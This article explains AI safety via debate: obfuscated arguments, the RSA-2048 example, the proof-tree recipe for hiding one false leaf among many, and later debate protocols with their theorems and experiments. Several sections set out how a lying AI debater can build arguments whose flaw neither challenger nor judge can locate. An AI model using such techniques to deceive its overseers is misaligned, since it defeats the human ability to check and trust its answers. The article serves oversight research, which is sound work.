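In the RSA-2048 debate, the challenger knows that the claim is false but can't locate the false part. The liar says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. As Barnes and Christiano state them, these subclaims can both be false, because RSA-2048 is the product of two primes and X may lie between them. If X is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048, the second subclaim must be false, because the larger prime factor is above the square root. A challenger who notices this can safely attack the second subclaim.

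A careful liar can avoid this. Every number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the liar only has to deny the factors up to that point:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from 2 up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X and up to its square root.

Exactly one of these ranges contains the smaller factor, so exactly one subclaim is false. The liar chooses X so that both debaters think the two ranges are equally likely to contain the factor. When the challenger picks a range, the liar splits that range in the same way.

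A challenger who picked correctly about a thousand times in a row would narrow the range to a single number. The judge could then divide RSA-2048 by that number and see that the liar was wrong. By then, the challenger would have factored RSA-2048. If it guesses, its chance of picking correctly a thousand times is less than one in 10^300.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof behind the primality test is much easier than factoring the number. If the dishonest debater can't find a mistake in that short proof, there probably isn't one, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. They used the example because it is simple, then looked for arguments where the difference is harder to explain.

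The same problem can arise whenever a debate is about whether something exists. Barnes and colleagues imagine a question about whether any string of zeros and ones has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist but doesn't know which string it is. The dishonest debater claims that none exists and splits the strings into two cases, for example those starting with 0 and those starting with 1. If exactly one string of 100 digits has the property, an honest debater who picks cases at random will find it about once in 10^30 debates.

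A challenger may be unable to find an error even when there are enormously many. Suppose a hash function turns every 300-digit string of zeros and ones into a 256-digit fingerprint. There are more strings than fingerprints, so some strings must share a fingerprint. The claim that no two strings do is therefore false. If the function spreads its fingerprints evenly, about 2^343 pairs of strings contradict the claim. But there are about 2^599 pairs altogether, so a randomly chosen pair has only about a 1 in 2^256 chance of contradicting it. Refereed delegation is safe because nobody can find such a pair for the hash function it uses, and a challenger debating this claim would fail for the same reason.

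### One false leaf among 1,024

The RSA example depends on a famously difficult problem, but Barnes and Christiano's recipe for hiding a lie behind uncertain statements works for any false claim. A truth table shows why the recipe always produces exactly one false leaf.

X → Y means "if X, then Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false. The liar defends the false claim F with A and A → F, then picks two more uncertain statements, B and C, to defend A and A → F.

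- A splits into B → A and (B → A) → A.
- A → F splits into C → (A → F) and (C → (A → F)) → (A → F).

Both splits are valid because each pair of subclaims has the form "X" and "if X, then the claim". The table shows the four leaves, and F is false in every row.

| Case | B → A | (B → A) → A | C → (A → F) | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
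| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |

B matters only when A is false, and C matters only when A is true, so the four rows cover every possibility. Exactly one leaf is false in each row. If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

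The same thing happens at every later split. Take any claim P and split it into B → P and (B → P) → P:

- If P is true, both subclaims are true, because a conditional with a true conclusion is always true.
- If P is false and B is true, only the first subclaim is false.
- If P is false and B is false, only the second subclaim is false.

So a true claim always splits into two true subclaims, and a false one always splits into one true and one false. After d rounds, a false claim has produced 2^d leaves, exactly one of which is false.

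The liar uses B → A instead of B because B can be false even when A is true. If the liar split A into B and B → A, a true A with a false B would have a false subclaim under it, giving the challenger a second error to find. B → A is always true when A is true, and has an even chance of being true when A is false. For arguments in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano recommend subclaims with roughly the same property, which are probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They also recommend that the subclaims sound like something an honest debater would say.

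A challenger that picks at random reaches the false leaf in one of every 1,024 ten-round debates on average. It would need about 710 debates to have an even chance of reaching it at least once.

To do better than chance, the challenger has to find out whether A is true, then whether B or C is, and so on. That is only one statement per round, but the liar can choose statements that the challenger can't settle. If the challenger is a copy of the liar, the liar can easily do this by choosing statements that it can't settle itself. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar doesn't know where the error is and has no need to change its story, so its copies can answer every question consistently.

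After the construction's ten rounds of pure logic, the last leaf depends on statements that neither debater could settle, and the judge probably can't settle them either. To win, a liar needs statements that eventually lead to something the judge finds plausible, so the construction mainly shows how few errors a false argument needs.

### Sharing out an error evenly

The liar needs uncertain statements at every step of the logical construction, but needs only a good estimate to hide an error in a counting problem.

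Barnes and colleagues suppose that the debaters can count exactly within small intervals but have to estimate the count in larger ones, except for a few whose exact totals they know. The liar overstates one of these totals and splits the interval in two. For each part, the liar claims the estimated count plus half the difference between the overstated total and the sum of the two estimates.

Suppose an interval contains 1,024 blocks, each small enough to count exactly. Both debaters know that the true total is 80,000, and the liar says 80,008. These numbers are made up, but the method is theirs:

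| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 40,100 | 39,860 | 79,960 |
| Liar's claim | 40,124 | 39,884 | 80,008 |
| True count | 40,120 | 39,880 | 80,000 |

The estimates add up to 48 less than the liar's total, so the liar adds 24 to each. Both claims are then four too high. The challenger knows that at least one claim is wrong, but it has the same estimates and each claim is 24 above its estimate, so it can only guess which to attack.

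After three rounds, an interval has a surplus of about one on average. If the total surplus is split into eight separate errors of one each, a challenger who picks at random reaches a wrong block in fewer than 1% of debates.

A lie of this kind has to be small, and the liar needs accurate estimates. If the liar had overstated the total by 512 instead of eight, half of the blocks would be off by one, and random picks would easily find an error. Inaccurate estimates would also create extra errors, with some counts too high and others too low.

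### "One of these is wrong, but I don't know which"

In all these examples, an honest challenger can say that at least one subclaim is false but that it can't tell which. It would help if the judge could accept this as a refutation.

But a dishonest challenger can say the same thing about a sound argument. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side argues that a primality test shows the number isn't prime, and that a proof shows the test is reliable. The proof has two parts, a lemma and the step from the lemma to the test's reliability. The dishonest debater can say that it doesn't know which part is wrong, but that one of them must be, because the number has no prime factors.

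Suppose the challenger replies that some step must be wrong but cannot say which. If the judge accepts this reply, no long argument can win, even if every step is correct. If the judge rejects it, a dishonest debater can win with any false argument whose error is hard enough to find. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument *obfuscated*. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which ones.

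Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much, because every step in the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Suppose the judge thinks an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. If the judge checks 100 leaves, drawn at random with replacement, and all are true, it should be only about 52% confident that the argument is sound. After 1,000 such checks, it should be about 73% confident.

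If the judge could make that many checks, debate would hardly be necessary. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could then write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

The honest debater has a way out if it can convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. This is how it could win the RSA debate. It fails in three situations:

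- The opponent really couldn't be expected to find the error.
- The honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent could.
- The honest debater knows that the opponent could, but only from experience that it can't explain to the judge.

A commenter suggested that the debaters could argue directly about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the evidence may be little more than a feeling. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it. In her 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because energy arguments are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges of a highly capable AI system would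 have the same difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano also looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but two candidates can also appear in honest arguments. The first is that the argument doesn't match the reasons that led the debater to its answer. Honest debaters often rely on intuitions and shortcuts that the judge won't accept, so they too have to build a different argument for the debate. The second is that the argument is long and collapses if one step is wrong.

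The judge could instead treat the question as unresolved. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. In a game too long to finish, a player can show this by playing until time runs out. They warned that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything. Obfuscated arguments make that outcome more likely, because a liar can produce a draw on a question the honest debater could otherwise answer. Barnes told Filan that her team worried about draws as much as about wins for the liar, because a method that always ends in a draw can't be used.

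### Knowing an answer without having an argument for it

The challenger has the most difficulty finding the false subclaim when it knows the answer by some means other than step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning through implications from knowledge gained by learning patterns from data. Debate mainly checks the first kind.

An expert may be justified in being 90% confident of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years, but writing out an argument for it in steps a layperson can check may take far too long. Barnes and Christiano think there are many more questions that experts can answer with this kind of confidence than questions with a checkable argument. If a liar offers an argument in steps meant for a layperson, the expert may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails, as happened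 in some of the team's physics debates.

The problem has two versions. In the first, every argument that people could understand is so long and awkward that the model can't find errors in it. In the second, the model could find an error in such an argument, so its failure to find one is good evidence that there is none. But the judge has no way to know that the model could have found one.

Barnes gave Filan an example from training. Suppose a model trusts a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training data. To defend it in a debate, the model could say how well the rule did on each half of the data and let the opponent challenge either figure. The debate could then keep halving the data, as in the prime count. But the model probably didn't keep a record of how the rule did on each piece of data. Neither debater would know the correct figures, so the challenger couldn't tell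 which half to attack.

Replacing the opponent's choice with another method wouldn't necessarily solve this. Iterated amplification has no challenger, but it also splits questions into subquestions. A reader asked how obfuscated arguments affect it and was told that the equivalent is a set of subquestions the model can't answer. People can't always tell a tree of such subquestions from a good one without looking through all of it.

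### How much debaters with limited computing power can settle

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could navigate enormous arguments and that judges could trust the result. They later concluded that this was "overly optimistic" and that, if the honest debater has limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to check.

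If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can settle only problems in MA, far short of the PSPACE result for debaters with unlimited computation.

*MA* stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a game between a wizard with unlimited computing power and a king with an ordinary computer. Merlin writes down one proof of polynomial length. Arthur then checks it in polynomial time and may make random choices as he does so. A problem is in MA if Arthur can check the answers in this way:

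- If the right answer is "yes", there is a proof that Arthur accepts at least two-thirds of the time.
- If the right answer is "no", Arthur rejects every proof at least two-thirds of the time.

Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check. If he made no random choices and no mistakes were allowed, the definition would be the same as NP's.

Like Arthur, a debater with limited computing power can look for an error only by reading the whole argument or by checking random parts of it. A model's training may have given it a clever argument that nobody could have found from scratch, just as Merlin supplies a proof that Arthur couldn't have found. But the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

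MA lies inside Σ₂P, the class for a perfectly played debate in which Alice speaks once and Bob replies once. Many theorists suspect that MA is no larger than NP. In this analogy, then, extra rounds between limited debaters don't add much to the set of questions a debate can settle. Barnes and Christiano offer this as an informal conclusion about the rules they had at the time, and they don't prove that no other rules could do better.

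Debate would still be useful within this limit, because a model can write and check arguments much too long for a person to read. But either the arguments must be small compared with the computation used in training, or wrong arguments must contain so many errors that random picks will find one. If 5% of the leaves in a bad argument are false, a challenger who picks at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one in 50 debates. With one false leaf in 1,024, that chance is about 5%.

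Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. They thought researchers could either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably locate the errors, or find reasons to trust what models learn from data without checking it through debate. Barnes told Filan that her team's experiments had not firmly established the problem, but that she was pessimistic and thought debate would need another component.

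## Can the rules work when the challenger does not know which subclaim is false?

The proof that an honest challenger wins assumes that the challenger picks a false subclaim in every round. Nobody can do that reliably against an obfuscated argument, whose error neither debater can locate. Between 2023 and 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and several co-authors designed three protocols that require less of the challenger. In doubly-efficient debate, the defender writes out the whole argument. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger assigns probabilities to the subclaims and the defender picks the branch. In the third protocol, from 2026, the challenger again picks the branch, but does so at random, with weighted probabilities.

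### Writing out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument works because its tree of subclaims is too large for either debater to read. In doubly-efficient debate, the challenger checks every step the defender has written out before disputing one. It is called doubly-efficient because Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to limit both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

If the argument has T steps, an honest debater's computation grows in proportion to T log T, so arguing honestly takes little more work than solving the problem directly. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the RSA-2048 debate, a liar could easily make a false claim that no one had enough computing power to refute. Here a liar can still hide one false step among a million true ones, but the challenger is able to check them all.

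Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but no expert has time to read every draft during training. In doubly-efficient debate, a second model reads the whole contract, and the expert reads only the passage that the second model disputes.

The protocol also covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the plan is to combine the existing studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would see such a flaw in it. If the challenger disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

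This version works only if small errors in the probabilities can't add up to a large error in the answer. The theorem covers only plans whose result shifts by at most K times the largest shift in any human answer's probability. The number of human answers then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the argument's length. This is what the theorem means by a constant amount of human judgement, but the amount can be large. With K = 1, the constants in the written protocol require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A practical version might need far fewer, since the theorem is about how the required resources grow and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

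The protocol's main drawback is that it gives up recursion. The defender must be able to write an argument that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end, but debate was meant to handle questions whose arguments are too long for that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained that, in software, the defender would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. The debaters also have to predict human judgement accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments under future work in their slides on doubly-efficient debate for a 2024 machine learning conference.

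### A round of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but does not require the challenger, whom the paper calls the estimator, to identify the false subclaim. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the defender, or prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

Before the first round, the defender answers the question and the challenger states how likely that answer is to be right. The defender earns a small opening reward in proportion to this probability. Each round then goes like this:

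1. The defender says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The defender breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The challenger gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and applies the aggregation rule to it. If the result differs from the challenger's earlier probability in the direction the defender named, the defender gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the defender loses it. The challenger's score is the reverse.
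5. The defender picks a subclaim. The challenger's probability for that subclaim is the number in dispute in the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the claim itself, and the gap between the verdict and the challenger's probability sets the reward.

The defender now chooses the branch, so it can again steer the judge to a true subclaim. It gains from this only if the challenger doubted that subclaim. If the challenger rated the subclaim 99% likely to be true, the defender can gain at most 0.01 by having the judge confirm it.

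Suppose that a lying defender offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The challenger gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one will fail. If the defender picks one and calls 90% too low, the defender gains 0.1 when the judge confirms it, nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the judge rejects it, once in ten, for an average of zero. Calling 90% too high also averages zero. Under these rules, the challenger wins if neither side can find the flaw. Under the older rules, the liar would usually have won, because the challenger would probably have picked a true subclaim.

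### Stability, and how an honest defender wins

The same scoring could hurt an honest defender, because a dishonest challenger can spread its doubts thinly over many subclaims.

Suppose a claim counts as true if at least two of three studies support it, and all three do. The challenger falsely says that the claim is only 20% likely, and the defender says that this is too low. The challenger has two options:

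- It can tell the truth about the studies and rate each at 100%. The aggregation rule then makes the claim certain, and the defender collects the difference of 0.8.
- It can stay consistent with its lie. The claim must then come out false 80% of the time, which happens only when two studies fail together. The thinnest way to spread the doubt is to choose the failing pair at random, which gives each study a 53% chance of failing. The defender picks any study, the judge finds that it supports the claim, and the defender collects 0.53.

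If the claim had required 100 subclaims to be true, the challenger could have made it false 80% of the time by making one randomly chosen subclaim false. Each subclaim would then have only a 0.8% chance of being false, and the defender could gain at most 0.008 from the judge's verdict.

A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the result has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For the three studies, ρ is 1.5, since 0.8 is 1.5 times 0.53. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100.

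The protocol fixes ρ in advance and makes each round count ρ times as much as the one before, so that a challenger can't profit by lying early and taking a small penalty later. In the example with three studies, the opening reward has a weight of 4/9, the first round 2/3 and the judge's verdict 1. An honest challenger, who rates the claim at 100%, gives the defender 0.44 points in total. A lying challenger gives away only 0.09 points at the start, but then loses about 0.53 whichever option it takes. The defender ends with 0.62, so the challenger does 0.18 points worse by lying.

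If an honest defender has a stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim it might have to defend, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. This completeness guarantee holds however much computing power the challenger has.

### What the protocol guarantees against a liar

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscating defender to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where.

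The challenger can succeed without knowing which subclaim is false if it has probabilities for the answers that the defender can't distinguish from the right answers. The proof that such probabilities exist builds them step by step, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. Whenever the defender is able to build a test that separates these probabilities from the truth, on average over many questions, the procedure adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. The defender then can't predict where the challenger is wrong, so it can gain at most a tiny reward from the challenger's errors.

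Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires the correct answers. It shows that a suitable challenger exists and isn't much bigger than the defender, but training still has to find that challenger. The challenger's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10^89 for 99, so the protocol is practical only if the defender uses a few subclaims at a time.

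The soundness guarantee limits a defender's average reward over all questions to its share of right answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term. A defender that is right 90% of the time can therefore earn at most about 90% of what an always-honest defender earns, and it does best by being right more often. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the challenger will win any particular debate against a false answer.

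The challenger's strategy also depends on the defender's. The guarantee is for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers update the challenger several times for each update to the defender, so that the defender always trains against a near-best reply. They add that developers could tell from the defender's average reward whether training had worked.

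A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if the defender knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A defender that is much stronger or very different could make arguments the challenger can't defend against. Under the new rules, the challenger doesn't need to know where the error is, provided the defender doesn't know either.

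### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. In a footnote to the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the error to the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had joined as authors, found and fixed it.

The old definition limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones. The new definition limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, meaning the chance that each subclaim is true without conditioning on the other answers. The two definitions treat coordinated errors very differently.

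Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and 66 support it. Seventeen of those would have to fail to overturn the majority. Two challengers both give each of the 66 papers a 10% chance of failing:

- One treats the failures as independent. Seventeen or more then fail about once in 5,000 draws.
- The other says that failures come in groups, so that either all 66 papers hold up or a random 17 fail together. With the same 10% chance for each paper, the majority now falls 39% of the time.

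The two cases have the same marginal probabilities but different conditional probabilities, because in the second case each failure makes the others much more likely. A definition that uses marginal probabilities therefore has to allow for coordinated doubts, and it counts an argument as stable only if the argument withstands them. The 99 papers meet this definition with a ρ of about 4.

The 2025 post also reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge directly. The proof used John von Neumann's method of correcting errors in unreliable machines by majority vote, but it was for the version with the faulty definition. Even then, Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

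### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed it would change, but the July 2026 revision still has it.

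Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked her why. She mainly answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original 2020 post. A judge could always have been safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had posed the problem of telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, so that the honest ones could still win.

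In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side relies on a proof that a primality test is reliable. A long proof isn't stable, because it fails if any step fails. Barnes told another reader that the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, and the corrected definition is no more lenient. The condition therefore excludes the honest proof along with the liar's list of ranges, unless the proof has very few steps.

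Irving agreed with her first comment. He hoped for more experiments with human debaters and for datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments, since he thought most experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau had suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still see the result as significant, because it shows that these arguments threaten only completeness. He has a point, since a judge told to ignore suspicious arguments has to decide which ones are suspicious, whereas in prover-estimator debate the scoring does that without the judge reading the argument. But honest arguments of the kind Barnes cared about still lose.

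She saw two ways forward. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short argument based on independent lines of evidence. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with such arguments. The second was a protocol that could identify cases where debaters would easily find any flaw. For example, a mathematician can quickly see whether a lemma is right, even in a long proof, but can't see which range contains a prime factor.

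The defender also has to be able to answer the questions that independent evidence raises. Irving pointed out that a mathematical transformation can give any problem plenty of independent evidence, but the defender would have no idea how to answer the resulting questions.

### A lottery with computed weights

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen give the choice of branch back to the challenger in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their protocol sets a limit ρ on how fragile an argument may be. In each round:

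1. The defender breaks the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Under the aggregation rule, the answers must support the defender's answer to the claim.
2. The challenger calculates how easily errors in the answers could change the result. If the number is above ρ, the defender loses at once.
3. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on the defender's answer to it.

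When the rounds run out, the judge checks the last answer.

The calculation uses *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask about its input. Take the defender's list of answers. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the result if all of them were reversed. When the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity is the most weight anyone can spread over the sensitive blocks without putting more than 1 unit on any single answer. As a linear program, with a weight w_B for each sensitive block B:

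> Maximise the sum of all w_B, where every w_B is at least 0 and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

The value is high when an argument can go wrong in many ways that barely overlap, which gives a liar many places to hide an error.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each of the q answers:

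> Minimise t₁ + … + t_q, where every weight tᵢ is at least 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The challenger solves the dual, which gives each subclaim a weight. The sum of the weights shows whether the argument is within the limit, and each weight divided by that sum is the probability of drawing that subclaim.

For the 99 papers, the best solution gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 papers that the defender says support the claim, and 0 to the other 33. Any sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weights add up to at least 1. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If all 99 subclaims must be true and the defender says they are, each answer is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99.

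This quantity is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate. The weights on the blocks correspond to a dishonest challenger's probabilities for which answers fail together, and the limit on each answer corresponds to its marginal probability of failing.

### Why each draw finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ

> If the defender's answer to the current claim is wrong and the defender passes both checks, the challenger draws a wrongly answered subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

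Let B be the set of subclaims that the defender answered wrongly. By the existence argument, B is not empty. B is also a sensitive block, because reversing every answer in B gives the list of correct answers, which changes the output of the aggregation rule from the defender's result to the correct one. So the weights in B add up to at least 1. The weights of all the answers add up to at most ρ, because the defender passed the check. The probability of drawing a subclaim from B is the weight of B divided by the total weight, so it is at least 1/ρ.

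The original existence argument shows only that B is not empty, while this version shows that B has a definite share of the weight. The challenger can use that fact without knowing whether any particular subclaim is true, though it must understand the structure of the argument.

If the draw lands in B, the defender starts the next round with a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance of reaching a wrong answer that the judge can reject is at least 1/ρ^d.

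The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas in prover-estimator debate it holds only on average. The challenger also follows the same strategy whatever the defender does. Honest play is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, so neither has to work out the other's strategy. The researchers expect this to make training more stable.

### The numbers for 99 papers

Suppose the limit is ρ = 4, every claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and the debate lasts three rounds. A lying defender loses each debate with probability at least 1/64, so repeating the debate 293 times catches the lie with at least 99% probability. The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves.

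The limit needed to admit a claim depends on how large a majority the defender claims. The table gives the smallest whole-number limit for each claim, assuming the same majority at all three levels.

| Papers the defender says support the claim | Papers a liar must misdescribe | Sensitivity | Limit needed | Debates needed to catch a lie with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 2 | 35 |
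| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 4 | 293 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 6 | 993 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | About 576,000 |

If all 99 subclaims must be true, ρ is 99 and the figure rises to about 4.5 million, which is more than the number of leaves, so checking every leaf would take less work.

The sensitivity depends on the defender's answers as well as on the rule. Under the rule "all must be true", a false "no" is easy to catch because the only sensitive block is the full set of the defender's denials. ρ is therefore 1, and the challenger is certain to pick a false answer.

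The limit on ρ doesn't by itself exclude obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano's recipe splits each claim into two subclaims that must both be true, which gives a ρ of only 2 and passes the check. But after ten rounds, the challenger's guaranteed chance of finding the error is only 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as picking at random. A liar who halves the set of possible factors of RSA-2048 a thousand times also passes, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10^301. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, as it is with 99 papers.

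The proof also assumes that the judge is always right about the last answer. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true answers at random, an honest defender will almost certainly lose at least one of 293 debates, so a single loss is no longer enough to reject the original answer. The judge would instead have to distinguish an honest defender, who would lose about 2% of debates, from a liar, who would lose at least 3.5%, and that would take many more debates.

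### Why a cleverer challenger can't do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound that applies when human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the debaters and the judge can learn about it only from the answers to their questions.

The proof assumes conditions that strongly favor the honest side. It treats the challenger and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole argument tree, can talk to the defender without limit, and can ask m questions about human judgement. Each leaf is a different question, and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split.

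Suppose the claim is true and the checker asks about each leaf with some probability. Because the sensitive blocks overlap so little, there is always a set of leaves whose answers, if reversed, would make the original claim false, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If exactly those answers were reversed, the checker would behave the same way unless it asked about one of those leaves.

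A checker that is right at least 99% of the time in both worlds therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 63 questions, while the protocol uses 293. For three levels of 99 subclaims that must all be true, the checker must question about 951,000 of the 970,299 leaves. No rule for choosing the branch can avoid this lower bound, because the proof already allows the checker to use any rule.

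The bound covers the debaters' work as well as the human's. The debaters are supposed to know how people would answer, so when a challenger checks a leaf against its own knowledge, that counts as a question. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the questions put to an actual human to one, but the debaters would still have to go through the whole tree.

The difficulty depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that the leaves ask different questions, and that human judgement is a black box. If many leaves repeat the same question, a few answers can settle all of them. The best-known results on checking long computations rely on examining the computation's code, so using them here would require reading the code of human judgement. The researchers think this is implausible, but hope that some weaker relaxation will help. They also wonder whether a challenger that can solve the same problems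 as the defender could exploit the defender's limits.

### True arguments that the rules refuse

Both protocols built on stability reject some correct arguments. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support a claim. With the sensitivity limit at 4, an honest defender who reports this loses immediately, because the sensitivity is about 5.5. Developers can raise the limit to 6, but then catching a liar takes 993 debates instead of 293. If only 50 papers support the claim, the defender is still right, but any limit high enough to accept the argument would require too many debates.

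The researchers consider this reasonable when people have to make fuzzy judgements at each step. If the conclusion depends on whether one paper out of 99 is sound, and experts disagree about that paper, a confident verdict would be a mistake anyway. This reasoning doesn't apply to mathematics, where a proof with a thousand necessary steps can be completely reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debate only the other subclaims.

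It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues note in their safety case that prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but not useful. They left the space for evidence of stability blank because they weren't yet sure how to support the claim. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research, and they worry that research taste may be hard to defend in explicit steps.

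A defender needs only one stable argument for each true answer, even if most of the arguments it could give are fragile. Since fragile arguments lose, training should reward a defender for looking for separate lines of evidence, if any exist.

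## How well do people and AI models find the false part?

The theorems about recursive debate assume that the challenger can find the false subclaim. Only experiments can show how often people and models succeed, and very few have included branching debates.

### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

The OpenAI team began in 2019 with a conventional design in which debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It wanted to compare these judges with people who had seen nothing and people who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

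Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan because they doubted that workers who rushed through the tasks would provide good data. They switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. So the team stopped looking for a small statistical edge and aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts in ten minutes. In theory, an honest debater has a systematic advantage, so a format that makes honesty only slightly better than lying falls short of the theory. The team could also see much faster whether a new rule met the higher target.

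The questions from *Thinking Physics* sound simple. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong, that debaters reliably get right, and that no single argument settles. It had trouble with a question about slinky springs. Videos clearly show what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why.

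In one free-text debate, the honest side asked the opponent to imagine ice that freezes unevenly, so that its density varies, and to say whether the water level would still stay the same. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Structured rounds made such evasion harder, and cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguous wording. The team then ran into arguments too big for either debater to understand.

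Barnes ran into one of these while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction the two streams must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue from the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as its height doesn't change. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, which would push its water farther. The principle also assumes that no energy is lost, so friction couldn't explain the difference. As the honest debater, she was therefore fairly sure that some step was wrong, but she couldn't find it.

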